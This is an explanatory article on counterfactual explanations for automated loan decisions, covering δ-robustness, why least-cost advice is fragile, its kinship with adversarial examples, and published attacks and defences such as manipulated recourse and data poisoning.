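# Attacks on Counterfactual Explanations and Formal Verification of Their Robustness

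## What is a counterfactual explanation, and what does it mean to attack one?

A counterfactual explanation explains a decision by describing a slightly different case in which the decision would have gone the other way. When a bank's software turns down a loan application, the bank may tell the applicant that £5,000 more income would have secured the loan. Such explanations are part of explainable AI, research that tries to make the output of automated systems understandable to people. A small change to the recommended figures can sometimes bring the refusal back. Some researchers search for such changes, as an attacker would. Others use formal verification, the mathematical proof of properties of a program, to show that no change up to a stated size can undo a given explanation.

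Much of the work on counterfactual explanations goes back to a law article, *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017). It sought a form of explanation that companies could offer under European data protection law without disclosing how their models work. In its example, a loan applicant with an annual income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have led to an offer. This explanation includes only the outside fact on which the decision depended, and none of the millions of interacting variables that a modern neural network may contain. Wachter and colleagues hoped that such explanations would help people understand a decision, contest it, and change their circumstances to get a better one next time. Their use as advice suffers most directly when an explanation turns out to be fragile.

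### The loan case

*Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning*, a survey by Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024), gives the example of an applicant with an income of £50,000 who asks for a loan of £10,000 over 35 months and is refused. These three values are the factual input. The model is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, here "approve" and "reject". It first computes a number called the score. In the examples that follow, a score of 0 or more means approval.

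The same application with an income of £55,000 is a counterfactual, an altered input that the classifier puts in the other class. It is valid if the model gives the promised outcome for it. Its cost is its distance from the factual input, used as a proxy for the effort of making the change. The recourse is the change the bank advises, here an extra £5,000 a year.

A semifactual explanation is an altered input that the model still classifies the same way as the original. For example, a bank might tell a successful applicant that it would have approved the loan even at a lower income.

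### Searching for the cheapest change

Write x for the factual input, x′ for a candidate counterfactual and f for the classifier. The standard formulation of the search is:

minimise cost(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

The constraint enforces validity. The minimisation keeps the advice within reach, since someone on £50,000 gains little from hearing that the bank lends to people on £200,000. Jiang and colleagues point out that an exact solution may be practical only for certain types of classifier. Where the model's output varies smoothly with its inputs, as in most neural networks, researchers usually solve a relaxed version:

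minimise loss(x′) + λ · cost(x, x′)

Here a penalty replaces the hard requirement. The loss is large when the score of x′ is far from the desired value and shrinks as the score approaches it. A program can reduce the loss by following its slope, which it could not do with the class alone, because the class jumps from "reject" to "approve". The weight λ balances keeping the change small against reaching the desired score, with a higher λ favouring smaller changes.

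A toy example shows why λ must be chosen carefully. Suppose only income matters and the score is income minus 55, in thousands of pounds. Let the loss be the square of the score and the cost be the distance from 50. The standard formulation then gives an income of 55, while the relaxed one gives 55 − λ/2 (for any λ up to 10). With λ = 1 the search returns £54,500, and with λ = 0.1 it returns £54,950. The model rejects both. Wachter and colleagues, who attach λ to the loss instead of the cost, raise it step by step until the solution is close enough to the target. Anyone who uses the relaxed form should still check that the final result is valid.

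A poorly chosen cost function can also produce absurd advice. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, law school entrance exam score and race, then searched for the changes that would bring each student to the average predicted grade. With ordinary squared distance as the cost, and with race restricted to the two values in the data, the search result for one student raised the grade average from 2.7 to 8.4. Squared distance treats one grade point and one exam point as equal changes, although exam scores spread over a far wider range. To correct for this, they divided the change in each feature by its median absolute deviation, a measure of how much that feature typically varies in the data, and summed the absolute values. For the same student, the new search left the grade average unchanged and raised the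 exam score from 18.3 to 34.9. Summing absolute values also favours solutions that change few features, which are easier to put into a sentence.

### What δ-robustness requires

Now suppose that the values in x′ shift a little. *Towards Robust Contrastive Explanations for Human-Neural Multi-Agent Systems* (Leofante and Lomuscio, 2023) measures the shift with the ∞-norm, which is the largest change in any one feature. If one feature moves by 3 units, another by 1 and a third by 2, the ∞-norm of the change is 3. The inputs within a distance δ of the counterfactual form a ball, which is box-shaped under this norm because every feature may move by up to δ in either direction at the same time.

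The same δ applies to every feature, so the features need a common scale. Suppose the bank rescales each feature to run from 0 to 1, where incomes range from £0 to £100,000, terms from 0 to 100 months and amounts from £0 to £50,000. A δ of 0.01 then allows the income to vary by £1,000 in either direction, the term by one month and the amount by £500. The box around the counterfactual covers incomes from £54,000 to £56,000, terms from 34 to 36 months and amounts from £9,500 to £10,500. An applicant at one corner of the box earns £1,000 less than advised, wants to borrow £500 more and has a term that is off by a month.

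The definition concerns a classifier with two classes, 0 and 1, and a factual input in class 0. A counterfactual x′, for which f(x′) = 1, is robust up to magnitude δ if:

f(x′ + σ) = 1 for every perturbation σ with ‖σ‖∞ ≤ δ

For a semifactual, where f(x′) = 0, the condition is that f(x′ + σ) = 0 throughout the same box. An explanation that meets the condition is called δ-robust, and its robustness radius is the largest δ for which it is δ-robust. In the toy example, an advised income of £57,000 has a radius of £2,000, because the model approves every income from £55,000 upwards.

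The claim is strict because it covers every input in the box. A single failing input disproves it, however unlikely that input may be, while thousands of successful trials do not prove it. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, make the same distinction for classifiers in general. They call the search for violations auditing, and they stress that an audit that finds no violations does not prove there are none. Verification aims to certify that no violation exists within the chosen set of perturbations, and it takes far more computation. Leofante and Lomuscio used verification to check explanations for a credit-scoring network, and published the work at full length later that year as *Robust explanations for human-neural multi-agent systems with formal verification*.

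### Four things that can change

An explanation can also fail while the counterfactual stays exactly as the bank stated it. Jiang and colleagues sort the research on robustness by what changes:

- The counterfactual itself may change, which they call noisy execution. The bank advises a salary increase of £5,342.04, the applicant's employer offers a round £5,300, and the bank refuses again.
- The factual input may change. An applicant who asks for £16,000 receives quite different advice from one who asks for £15,000 and resembles the first in every other respect.
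- The model may change. By the time the applicant earns the advised £55,000, the bank has retrained its classifier on new data and the new version rejects the application.
- The choice among equally good models may change. An applicant cuts the request to £10,000 because one model would approve that sum, but the bank decides with another model of the same accuracy, which does not.

The subject here is changes to the counterfactual itself, but most work has addressed other problems. Of the 35 methods Jiang and colleagues list, 18 address changes to the model and nine address noisy execution.

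For changes to the factual input, the survey focuses on consistency. Two nearly identical applicants might both receive valid advice, but one might have to do much more than the other. An attacker can exploit this too. Jiang and colleagues describe 2021 work by Slack and others showing that the owner of a neural network can train it so that people outside a protected group always get easier recourse than people within it. This manipulation undermines fairness between groups, though every individual recommendation could still work as promised.

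The categories overlap in one case. Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, perturb the factual input but ask whether the recommended action still leads to approval. Suppose that no feature influences another and that the advice is to add a fixed amount θ to the features. A person who starts from x + σ instead of x then arrives at x + σ + θ, which is the original counterfactual x + θ shifted by the same error σ. If features do influence each other, as when a higher income also raises savings, a shift in one changes the others, and the final error may no longer equal σ. Leofante (2023), in the conference tutorial *Robust Explainable AI*, lists the method under input perturbations, while the survey he wrote with Jiang and others a year later lists it under noisy execution, and both placements are defensible.

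### The attacker and the applicant

In an interview with SAIL, a research group at Imperial College London, Leofante gave a hypothetical example of how noisy execution can go wrong. A system rejects a loan and recommends a salary increase of 10,000. The applicant gets an increase of 12,000, assuming that a higher salary can only help, but the system may reject the loan again. Noisy execution can thus fail even when the applicant exceeds the recommendation. Leofante attributes this to the structure of the network's decision boundaries, the surfaces that separate approved inputs from rejected ones. In the notation above, x′ is the application with the recommended salary and σ is the additional 2,000. If the system rejects the second application, the explanation is not δ-robust for any δ that allows a salary change of that size.

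A fraudster could also introduce the extra 2,000, either by altering the recommendation on its way to the applicant so that it reads 12,000 or by tampering with the salary figure in the new application. Either way, the classifier receives x′ + σ and computes the same score as before. The attack and the honest overshoot are mathematically the same perturbation of the counterfactual and differ only in who chooses σ. The applicant's σ results from a pay negotiation, whereas an attacker would choose one that brings back the refusal while attracting as little notice as possible.

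Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also group noise, adversarial manipulation and reporting errors into a single set of possible deviations, and require the recommended action to work under all of them. In one of their examples, nobody has made a mistake. A bank promises a customer a loan if she increases her savings by a given amount, and she does so. But her weekly working hours, which the advice never mentioned, have fallen slightly, and the classifier still predicts that she will default. This is a good reason to let every feature vary in the definition of δ-robustness, including those the recommendation doesn't change.

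Because the definition covers every σ in the box, a δ-robust explanation stays valid whether the change comes from an attacker or a careless applicant, as long as no feature moves by more than δ. This standard may be stricter than necessary for ordinary mistakes, since an explanation can fail in one remote corner of the box that an attacker would seek out but an honest applicant would almost never reach. Some researchers therefore treat σ as random noise and estimate the invalidation rate, the probability that a randomly perturbed counterfactual loses its validity. Jiang and colleagues consider the two measures complementary, with δ-robustness the more conservative.

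An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a classifier assign it to a different class. Wachter and colleagues remarked in 2017 that this is essentially "a counterfactual by a different name". Both come from a search for the smallest change that alters the classification. Attacking an explanation means running that search a second time, from the approved application at £55,000 to the nearest refusal.

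## Why can a tiny change break a counterfactual explanation?

The counterfactual that requires the smallest change lies on the decision boundary, so the nearest refusal is usually very close. If the counterfactual lay further inside the approved region, the applicant could do slightly less than the bank advised and still get the loan, so the advice would not be the smallest change. Minimizing the change therefore leaves no margin, and even a tiny deviation can turn the approval back into a refusal.

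### A linear example

Take a model with two features, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and this score:

score = 3 · income + savings − 2

The model is linear. It multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, here 3 for income and 1 for savings, adds the results and subtracts 2. Incomes from £0 to £100,000 and savings from £0 to £50,000 are each scaled to run from 0 to 1, so an applicant with an income of £40,000 and savings of £20,000 is at (0.40, 0.40). Her score is 1.2 + 0.4 − 2 = −0.4, and the bank refuses her.

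The boundary is the line where the score is 0. If we use ordinary straight-line distance, the shortest path to the boundary meets it at a right angle, so it runs in the direction of the weights (3, 1). A step of (0.12, 0.04) in that direction raises the score by 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.4 and reaches (0.52, 0.44), where the score is exactly 0. The bank therefore advises an income of £52,000 and savings of £22,000.

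If the applicant comes back with savings of £21,999, her score is just below 0 and the bank refuses her again. Any other change that lowers the score, however small, has the same effect. She could even earn £1,000 more than advised and still be refused if her savings were £2,000 short, because the extra income adds 0.03 to the score and the missing savings subtract 0.04. The counterfactual would still score 0 if the size of the change were measured differently. Using the sum of absolute changes gives an income of about £53,333 with savings unchanged, and using the ∞-norm gives (0.50, 0.50).

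Now suppose the bank recommends (0.58, 0.46), which is half as far again along the same line. The score there is 1.74 + 0.46 − 2 = 0.2. To find the robustness radius, look for the most damaging perturbation in the box. Both features may fall by δ at the same time, which lowers the score by 3δ + δ = 4δ. If a feature had a negative weight, as debt might, the worst case would raise it, so only the absolute size of each weight matters. The explanation stays valid as long as this worst-case loss is no larger than the score. For a linear model with weights w₁, …, wₙ, that gives:

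robustness radius = score / (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

Here the radius is 0.2/4 = 0.05, which means income can change by up to £5,000 and savings by up to £2,500 at the same time. The score at the worst corner of the box, (0.53, 0.41), is 1.59 + 0.41 − 2 = 0. The bank still approves at that corner, but any larger box contains points that the bank refuses. The same formula gives a radius of 0 at (0.52, 0.44).

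Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues prove a general version for linear classifiers. Requiring robustness is equivalent to raising the approval threshold by δ times the largest score change that a perturbation of size 1 can cause. With the ∞-norm and independent features, that change is the sum of the absolute weights. In the example, 3 · income + savings would have to reach 2.2 instead of 2, and (0.58, 0.46) is the nearest point that does.

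Even a comfortable score gives a small radius when the weights are large. With weights of 30 and 10, a score of 0.2 would give a radius of only 0.005. In neural networks, the weights can also change from one input to another. Many of these networks consist of rectified linear units, which replace negative values with 0. *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (Dissanayake and Dutta, 2024) explains that such a network computes a function made of many linear pieces. The radius formula works only inside one piece. Once the box reaches into a neighbouring piece, other weights apply, and a change that raised the score before may now lower it. A network can therefore reject someone for earning more than advised, which a linear model with a positive weight on income never does.

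### The fragility theorem

A radius of 0 is not peculiar to linear models. Theorem 1 of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues concerns the cheapest action that secures approval for a person x, and it has three conditions:

- The cost is a strictly convex function of the prescribed change θ, with its minimum at θ = 0. In plain terms, larger changes take more effort.
- Anyone who can make a change can also make any fraction of it.
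- Each feature is the sum of two parts: a function of the features that cause it, and a background term of its own. This holds automatically when no feature influences another.

Under these conditions, for every ε > 0 there is a person within distance ε of x for whom the same action fails. None of the conditions concerns the classifier. More training data or a better network therefore does not help, and even a classifier that never made a mistake would have fragile least-effort counterfactuals.

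The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the lowest-cost action for x worked for everyone within ε of x. Pick a feature that the action changes and that doesn't influence the others it changes, and shorten the change to that feature by a small amount α, no larger than ε. The shortened action takes x to the same point that the full action would take someone who started α further back. That person is within ε of x, so by assumption the full action works for them. The shortened action must then work for x at a lower cost, which contradicts the assumption that the original action had the lowest cost. In the example, if "add 0.12 to your income and 0.04 to your savings" worked for someone who started at an income of 0.39, then adding 0.11 and 0.04 would be enough for the applicant at 0.40. But that takes the applicant to (0.51, 0.44), which scores −0.03, so it is not enough.

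The first condition is stricter than necessary. The proof only requires that shortening a change reduces its distance. Straight-line distance meets this requirement, even though it grows at a constant rate along a line and so is not strictly convex.

The theorem considers changes to the person's features, while δ-robustness considers changes to the counterfactual. The two are equivalent when the advice is additive and the features are causally independent. For example, if the applicant's true income is 0.39 and she adds what the bank advised, she arrives at (0.51, 0.44), the same point we get by subtracting 0.01 from the counterfactual's income. In this setting, the theorem implies that the minimum-cost counterfactual has a robustness radius of 0.

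Errors in the starting values and errors in carrying out the advice have different effects if the advice sets targets instead of fixed increases, or if one feature causally influences another. Advice to reach £52,000 and £22,000 removes the effect of an error in the starting values, which is why Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues chose advice to add fixed amounts. The applicant can still miss the targets, so the counterfactual is no more robust to errors in carrying out the advice. Causal influence spreads an error from one feature to another. If savings move in step with income, someone whose income is 0.01 lower than reported ends up at (0.51, 0.43) after following the advice.

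The theorem doesn't cover methods that stop beyond the boundary. Some of the methods that Jiang and colleagues review do this deliberately by requiring a higher score, so the applicant has to change more. Other searches go too far by accident because they don't find the exact minimum. Consistent with this, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that perturbations of between a millionth and a hundredth of a standard deviation could undo standard advice, and that advice for linear classifiers, where a search can find the true minimum, was the most brittle.

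The second condition also fails when changes come in whole steps. Suppose the applicant cannot save more and can raise her income only through pay grades £5,000 apart. She needs £53,333, so she has to move up to £55,000, where her score is 0.05 and the radius is 0.0125.

Despite these exceptions, the problem still affects a good deal of research. According to *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026), the closest-point definition is still popular in research on the fairness and long-term effects of recourse. Vidal and Ferry argue that optimal counterfactuals are especially unstable when the bank retrains its model because they lie so close to the boundary.

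### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

Attackers and banks search for the same thing, the smallest change that alters a decision. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out how close the answers are. One of the attacks they studied, DeepFool, approximates the model by a linear one and takes the shortest step to its boundary:

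step = −(score / ‖w‖²) · w

‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, which is 9 + 1 = 10 in the example. For the applicant at (0.40, 0.40), the step is 0.04 · (3, 1) = (0.12, 0.04), so the attack ends at (0.52, 0.44), the same point the bank recommends. The search method of Wachter and colleagues gives this formula whenever it reaches a target score of exactly 0.

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested whether the match holds in practice by running explanation methods and attacks on the same people in real datasets. They then compared how each pair of methods ranked the features by how much to change them. A rank correlation of 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relation. On neural networks trained with two of the datasets, one on bail decisions and one on incomes, the method of Wachter and colleagues had average correlations of 0.92 to 0.97 with DeepFool and with an attack by Carlini and Wagner.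 Another explanation method, which uses a generative model to keep its suggestions realistic, had correlations of 0.98 and 1.00 with an attack that also uses a generative model. The correlations were lower, at 0.63 to 0.74, when only one method in a pair used a generative model.

Leofante summarises this work as showing that counterfactual explanations are often indistinguishable from adversarial examples. That is fair when the explanation method and the attack share a design, but the mixed pairs show that an explanation method can also produce points unlike those from the standard attacks. The experiment also let the explanation methods change every feature, including ones that no applicant can alter. A bank that rules out changes to age or race would probably get points less similar to those from an unrestricted attack.

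Researchers disagree about what, if anything, separates counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples. Wachter and colleagues suggested that attacks use unsuitable distances, which spread small changes over many variables, and that the altered images are unrealistic. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both suggestions because some attacks change a single pixel and some altered images still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed. In their view, the mathematics is identical, and the difference is whether the changed features mean anything to people, as income does to an applicant and the brightness of one pixel does not.

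In *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Freiesleben (2020) says that a model must misclassify an adversarial example but may classify a counterfactual correctly. A perfect classifier would therefore have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples. In his loan example, an applicant gets approval by claiming two more pets than she has. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) instead uses the size of the change, treating counterfactuals that stay close enough to the original as adversarial examples.

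Freiesleben's test seems the better one for loans because it explains what is wrong with the claim about the pets, which would be deceptive however large the number. But the test requires knowing whether a person with those features would really repay, and neither search uses that information. The point (0.52, 0.44) is a correct approval if she would repay and an adversarial example if she wouldn't, but the same calculation finds it in both cases.

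### Does a fragile counterfactual explain anything?

Jiang and colleagues imagine an applicant who learns that an income of £55,000 would be enough, earns £55,100 and is refused again. She may well suspect that the explanation was only an "artefact of the explainer", a by-product of the search with little connection to how the model decides. Her suspicion would have some basis. People hear "with £5,000 more, you would have been approved" as a statement about income in general and reasonably infer that £5,100 more would also be enough. If the approval holds only in a tiny range around the recommended figures, that inference is false, and the applicant has learned very little about the model.

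The explanation may still be true. As Wachter and colleagues define it, a counterfactual explanation describes the score the model would have returned for one particular set of values, with everything else constant, but not the scores for neighbouring values.

A single counterfactual with a radius of 0 can reveal an entire linear model. Dissanayake and Dutta prove that the line from an input to its closest counterfactual, in straight-line distance, always meets a smooth boundary at a right angle. In the linear example, the recommended changes are therefore in the same ratio as the weights, 3 to 1, and the applicant can find this ratio by comparing the two points. Since she also has a point on the boundary, she can draw the whole boundary and predict the bank's decision for everyone.

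A model with a curved boundary takes more explanations to copy. If the approved region is convex, meaning it has no dents, and its edge is smooth enough, each closest counterfactual supplies one flat side of the copy. With n counterfactuals and d features, the share of inputs on which the copy and the model disagree then shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−2/(d−1)). Doubling the number of counterfactuals therefore cuts the disagreement by about three quarters with two features, but by only about a seventh with ten.

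Freiesleben gives another reason to prefer the closest point as an explanation, even if it is fragile. A more distant point shows that certain changes are sufficient, but some of them may be unnecessary. He describes an alternative that makes the same changes as the closest counterfactual but also changes the applicant's gender from female to male. The model ignores gender, but the applicant would think it was a cause of the refusal. The more robust recommendation of (0.58, 0.46) has a milder form of this problem. An applicant who reads it as an explanation of the decision will believe that she fell £18,000 short on income and £3,000 short on savings, when £12,000 and £2,000 more would have been enough.

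Whether a fragile counterfactual explains anything depends on which changes break it. In the linear example, only changes that lower the weighted total of income and savings do so, and an applicant who falls short of the target can understand why she failed. The explanation was accurate, but it was poor advice because it left her no margin. If a network rejects her for earning more than the counterfactual specified, what she learned from the explanation was wrong, and calling it an "artefact" is much easier to defend. Both explanations can have a radius of 0, so telling them apart requires looking at which perturbation caused the failure as well as its size.

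## How is the change that breaks an explanation found?

How hard it is to find a breaking change depends on who is looking and what they know about the model. An attacker hardly needs to search when the bank gives least-cost advice. Virgolin and Fracaros (2022), in *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations*, prove that if the advice is optimal, falling short on any feature it changes brings back the refusal. Anyone who sees both the application and the advice can therefore break it by moving one recommended figure slightly back towards its old value, without knowing anything about the model. If the bank has added a margin, the attacker has to work out how wide it is and in which direction it is thinnest, which takes either knowledge of the model or many queries to it.

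### Who could alter an explanation

A dishonest intermediary, such as a loan broker who passes the bank's advice on to the applicant, is well placed to do this because they see both the applicant's current figures and the recommended ones, and can rewrite one set. Someone who intercepts the advice in transit may see only the recommended figures, and then can't tell whether the applicant was supposed to raise or lower each one. This attacker needs the model or a copy of it. Dissanayake and Dutta showed that an attacker can build a copy by collecting enough counterfactuals.

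The bank itself knows the model, the training data and the explanation method. If it acts in bad faith, it can train the model so that the explanations are misleading, without having to alter a message. An outsider who contributes training data has less control but can still move the decision boundary.

Changes also happen by chance. Virgolin and Fracaros mention delays, corrected measurements and inflation. Missing data is another source. *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs* (2026) examines whether advice computed from an incomplete record still works for the person's true values. Suppose the bank doesn't know the savings of the applicant with an income of 0.40, and fills in 0.40 when she has 0.30. The advice to add 0.12 to her income and 0.04 to her savings then takes her to (0.52, 0.34), where her score is −0.1.

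The attackers in this literature are hypothetical. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues allow for adversarial manipulation but describe no case of it. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues simulate a dishonest provider in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021). Artelt, Sharma and colleagues assume an attacker who can add training data in *The Effect of Data Poisoning on Counterfactual Explanations* (2024). Inflation and delays do occur, but Virgolin and Fracaros themselves chose how far each feature might drift. None of these studies reports a real applicant whose advice failed.

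### The attack as a search

The attacker's problem is the bank's search with the outcomes swapped:

minimise ‖σ‖ subject to score(x′ + σ) < 0

With the ∞-norm, the size of the smallest breaking change is the robustness radius, apart from the sliver needed to take the score from 0 to just below it. An attacker with a fixed allowance δ can instead look for the lowest score inside the box:

minimise score(x′ + σ) subject to ‖σ‖∞ ≤ δ

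If the result is negative, the explanation is not δ-robust.

For a linear model, one calculation solves either problem, because the weights give the direction and the score gives the distance. In the linear example, the advice (0.58, 0.46) has a score of 0.2 and a radius of 0.05. To keep the largest change to any one feature as small as possible, an attacker lowers both features by 0.05. The shortest step in straight-line distance is (−0.06, −0.02), which leads back to the fragile point (0.52, 0.44). An attacker who changes only one feature must lower the income by about £6,667 or the savings by £10,000. Each of these changes brings the score to exactly 0, and any further reduction brings back the refusal. The best choice for an attacker depends on what the applicant is likely to notice.

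For a neural network, the attacker uses the gradient, which lists how fast the score changes with each feature at a given point. The fast gradient sign method computes the gradient once, at x′, and moves every feature by δ in the direction that lowers the score. On a linear model, this reaches the corner of the box with the lowest score, but a network's gradient may change along the way. Projected gradient descent therefore takes many small steps, recomputes the gradient after each one, and moves the point back into the box whenever it leaves.

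Even repeated steps can end in the wrong place. Suppose the bank's model has one rectified linear unit that lowers the score for incomes above £60,000:

score = 3 · income + savings − 2 − 20 · max(0, income − 0.60)

At (0.58, 0.46) the extra term is 0, so the score is still 0.2 and the gradient still leads towards lower incomes. With an allowance of 0.04, the search ends at (0.54, 0.42), where the score is 0.04, so the attack seems to have failed. But (0.62, 0.42) is in the same box and has a score of −0.12, so the bank would refuse an applicant who earned £4,000 more than advised and saved £2,000 less. The search misses this point because it only takes steps that lower the score, and the score rises with income before it falls.

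The usual remedy is to repeat the search from random points in the box. In this example, any start with an income above 0.60 leads to the refusal. That region is a quarter of the box, so ten random starts all miss it about 6% of the time. With dozens of features, the failing region may be a far smaller share of the box. An unsuccessful attack therefore doesn't show that the explanation is robust. Leofante and Lomuscio avoid this uncertainty by using a verifier to identify the fragile explanations that other methods produce.

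The attack by Carlini and Wagner needs no allowance in advance. It looks for the smallest change directly, and it replaces the hard requirement with a penalty, as the relaxed search for counterfactuals does. In general terms:

minimise ‖σ‖² + c · max(0, score(x′ + σ))

The penalty applies while the score is positive and vanishes at 0. In the linear example, c = 0.02 gives a change of (−0.03, −0.01) and a score of 0.1, so the bank still approves. With c = 0.04 or more, the change is (−0.06, −0.02), which reaches the boundary. The attacker tries different values of c to find roughly the smallest that works, and aims for a slightly negative score to cross the boundary.

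Some models, such as random forests, have no useful gradient. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, so its output changes in jumps. Virgolin and Fracaros search such models for counterfactuals with a genetic algorithm, which needs only the model's decisions. It starts with 1,000 random candidates. In each of 100 rounds, it recombines them, alters some at random and keeps the better ones. An attacker could search for breaking changes in the same way, but that would take about 100,000 queries for a single explanation, which a bank might notice.

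### What the 2022 attack found

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues attacked advice for people in five datasets: COMPAS and Bail, which concern reoffending; Adult, which concerns income; South German Credit, which concerns loans; and a partly synthetic dataset modelled on loan approval. They trained a linear classifier and a neural network on each. For South German Credit and Bail, they treated the features as independent and used the search method of Wachter and colleagues. For the other three, they used a causal method by Karimi and others, in which a change to one feature also changes those that depend on it. They then ran the Carlini–Wagner attack to find the smallest shift in a person's features that made the advice fail.

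The shifts that succeeded were tiny, between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻² standard deviations. In the Adult data, where age has a standard deviation of 13.6 years, a shift entirely in age would be between about seven minutes and fifty days. These sizes mostly reflect how far each search happened to overshoot the boundary. They carry over directly to changes in the counterfactual only in the two datasets with independent features.

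In a second experiment, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues generated advice designed to withstand shifts of a given size, then attacked it. On linear classifiers, the attack never succeeded within that size. On networks, it broke some of the advice designed for shifts of 0.1 or 0.5 standard deviations. They had used gradient search to look for the worst case when generating the advice, and they attribute the failures to searches that stopped at a local worst case, as in the rectified-unit example.

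Newer measurements of this kind are scarce because recent work concentrates on explanations that fail when the model changes. Kostrzewa et al. (2026), in *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, list imperfect execution as a separate problem but then review methods for changed models. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (2026) also deals with changed models, and reports that the published robustness scores of different methods are not comparable. Its evaluation counts only explanations that were valid before the model changed, and separately reports how often each method produced an explanation and how large a change it recommended. The same precautions make sense for evaluating attacks, since an explanation that was already invalid cannot be broken.

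Gradient attacks still work against ordinary networks. *Counterfactual Training* used both the one-step and the repeated version in 2026, but against classifiers rather than explanations. On some real datasets, large enough perturbations cut the accuracy of conventionally trained networks almost to zero. It is an open question whether the sizes measured in 2022 still hold for current explanation methods.

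### Features the advice changes and features it leaves alone

Virgolin and Fracaros drew perturbations at random within realistic limits instead of searching for the worst case. They looked separately at the features that the counterfactual changes and those it leaves alone. They set limits for individual features in five datasets, on credit, income, house prices, factory productivity and reoffending. For example, savings may end up 10% above or below the target, and an inmate may be up to two years older than planned because of delays in the judicial system. They also marked which features a person cannot alter. They describe these choices as subjective and expect that specialists in each field would make better ones.

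If a feature that the advice tells the applicant to change shifts unfavourably, she can always make up the difference by changing it further, by the size of the shortfall. A shift in a feature that the advice leaves alone can be permanent. If the bank's model takes inflation into account and inflation rises, she can't bring it down, and she may never get the loan. In the reoffending data, such shifts often made the original target unreachable. They never did in the productivity data, because Virgolin and Fracaros had marked none of its features as unalterable.

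The features that the advice changes also proved easier to protect. No approved points lie between the original case and the optimal counterfactual, so the search only needs to include the largest possible shortfall in the cost of each candidate. For the other features, a large shift may be harmless while a smaller one does damage, so every value in the range would need checking. Virgolin and Fracaros instead tested 64 random points around each candidate, which often gave good protection but not enough on the credit and income data.

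Ordinary searches seldom produced robust advice by accident. With random forests, and a tolerance of 5% of each numerical feature's range, ordinary advice matched the version protected on both groups of features in 54% of the house price cases and in none of the income cases. Without protection, perturbations generally raised the total change required to between five and ten times what the applicant had planned, and to more than a hundred times in the income data. When no perturbation occurred, robust advice required between one and seven times as much change as ordinary advice. These multiples depend on the limits Virgolin and Fracaros chose, and a given setback produces a larger multiple when the planned change was small.

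### Attacks that leave the text alone

Slack and colleagues trained networks whose explanations seem to treat two groups equally, but a small secret shift in the input gives one group advice that is much easier to follow. In their illustration, a 32-year-old man applies for a loan of $1,243 over 24 months. With the ordinary search, his advice is to wait more than two years and borrow at least $200 less, and a woman gets similar advice. If the bank enters his age as 32.5, his advice is only to borrow $15 less and take one more month to repay.

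The attack works because many explanation methods move downhill from the original input, so the result depends on where they start. Slack and colleagues trained each network in two stages. In the first, they learned the network and a secret shift to the inputs together, keeping the predictions accurate, the shift small and the shifted inputs of the favoured group close to approval. In the second, they held the shift fixed and adjusted the network so that the recommended changes were equally large for both groups without the shift, but smaller for the favoured group with it. To do this, they had to calculate how the recommendations change with the network's weights. They derived this from the fact that a finished search ends where its objective is flat, so they didn't need to know how the explanation program works internally.

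They tested the networks on German Credit, with women as the protected group, and on Communities and Crime, which covers violent crime in American communities, with majority-black communities as the protected group. On the crime data, the changes recommended by the method of Wachter and colleagues had an average size of 35.7 for the protected group and 35.3 for the others, so an auditor would see almost equal treatment. The shift reduced the others' average to 1.8, a twentieth of what it had been. With three other explanation methods, it reduced that average by a factor of between 2.3 and 4.5. The disguise was less convincing for one of them, DiCE, which generates several different counterfactuals, because the two groups' averages without the shift were 49.6 and 42.6. The reported factors for German Credit were between 1.8 and 2.2, but some of the averages printed beside them don't match,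 so the crime results are the firmer evidence. Across both datasets, the manipulated networks lost at most 3.3 percentage points of accuracy.

To hide the inequality, the provider has to know which explanation method the auditor will use. Slack and colleagues consider this realistic because regulators often publish their tests, but they didn't examine whether a network trained to deceive one method also deceives another. The auditor can also add random noise to the starting point of the search. When Slack and colleagues tested this on the crime data, it reduced the twentyfold advantage to a factor of 1.2, though the network's accuracy was 75.3%, compared with 81.2% for an unmodified network.

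Data poisoning requires less control. In the attack described by Artelt and colleagues, the attacker can add cases to the training data, see the model's predictions and run a program that generates counterfactuals, but knows nothing about the model's internals. The aim is to make future advice harder to follow. The attacker computes the closest counterfactuals for rejected applicants near the boundary, then adds those points, or points somewhat beyond them, to the training data as rejections. In the linear example, (0.52, 0.44) would be added as a rejection. With enough such cases, the retrained model's boundary lies further from the applicants, so even an exact search that nobody has tampered with recommends larger changes. Advice that the bank gave before retraining may also stop working.

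Artelt and colleagues tried this on credit, diabetes and crime data with linear classifiers, random forests and neural networks. With 10% poisoned data, DiCE recommended larger changes in all nine combinations of dataset and classifier, as did a method that points to the nearest approved training case. On the credit data, where the size of a recommendation is the sum of the changes to all features, the median increase for DiCE ranged from 1.93 with neural networks to 7.59 with linear classifiers. FACE, which recommends a path of realistic intermediate steps, was harder to attack. Even with 40% poisoned data, its recommended changes did not get larger in three of the nine combinations.

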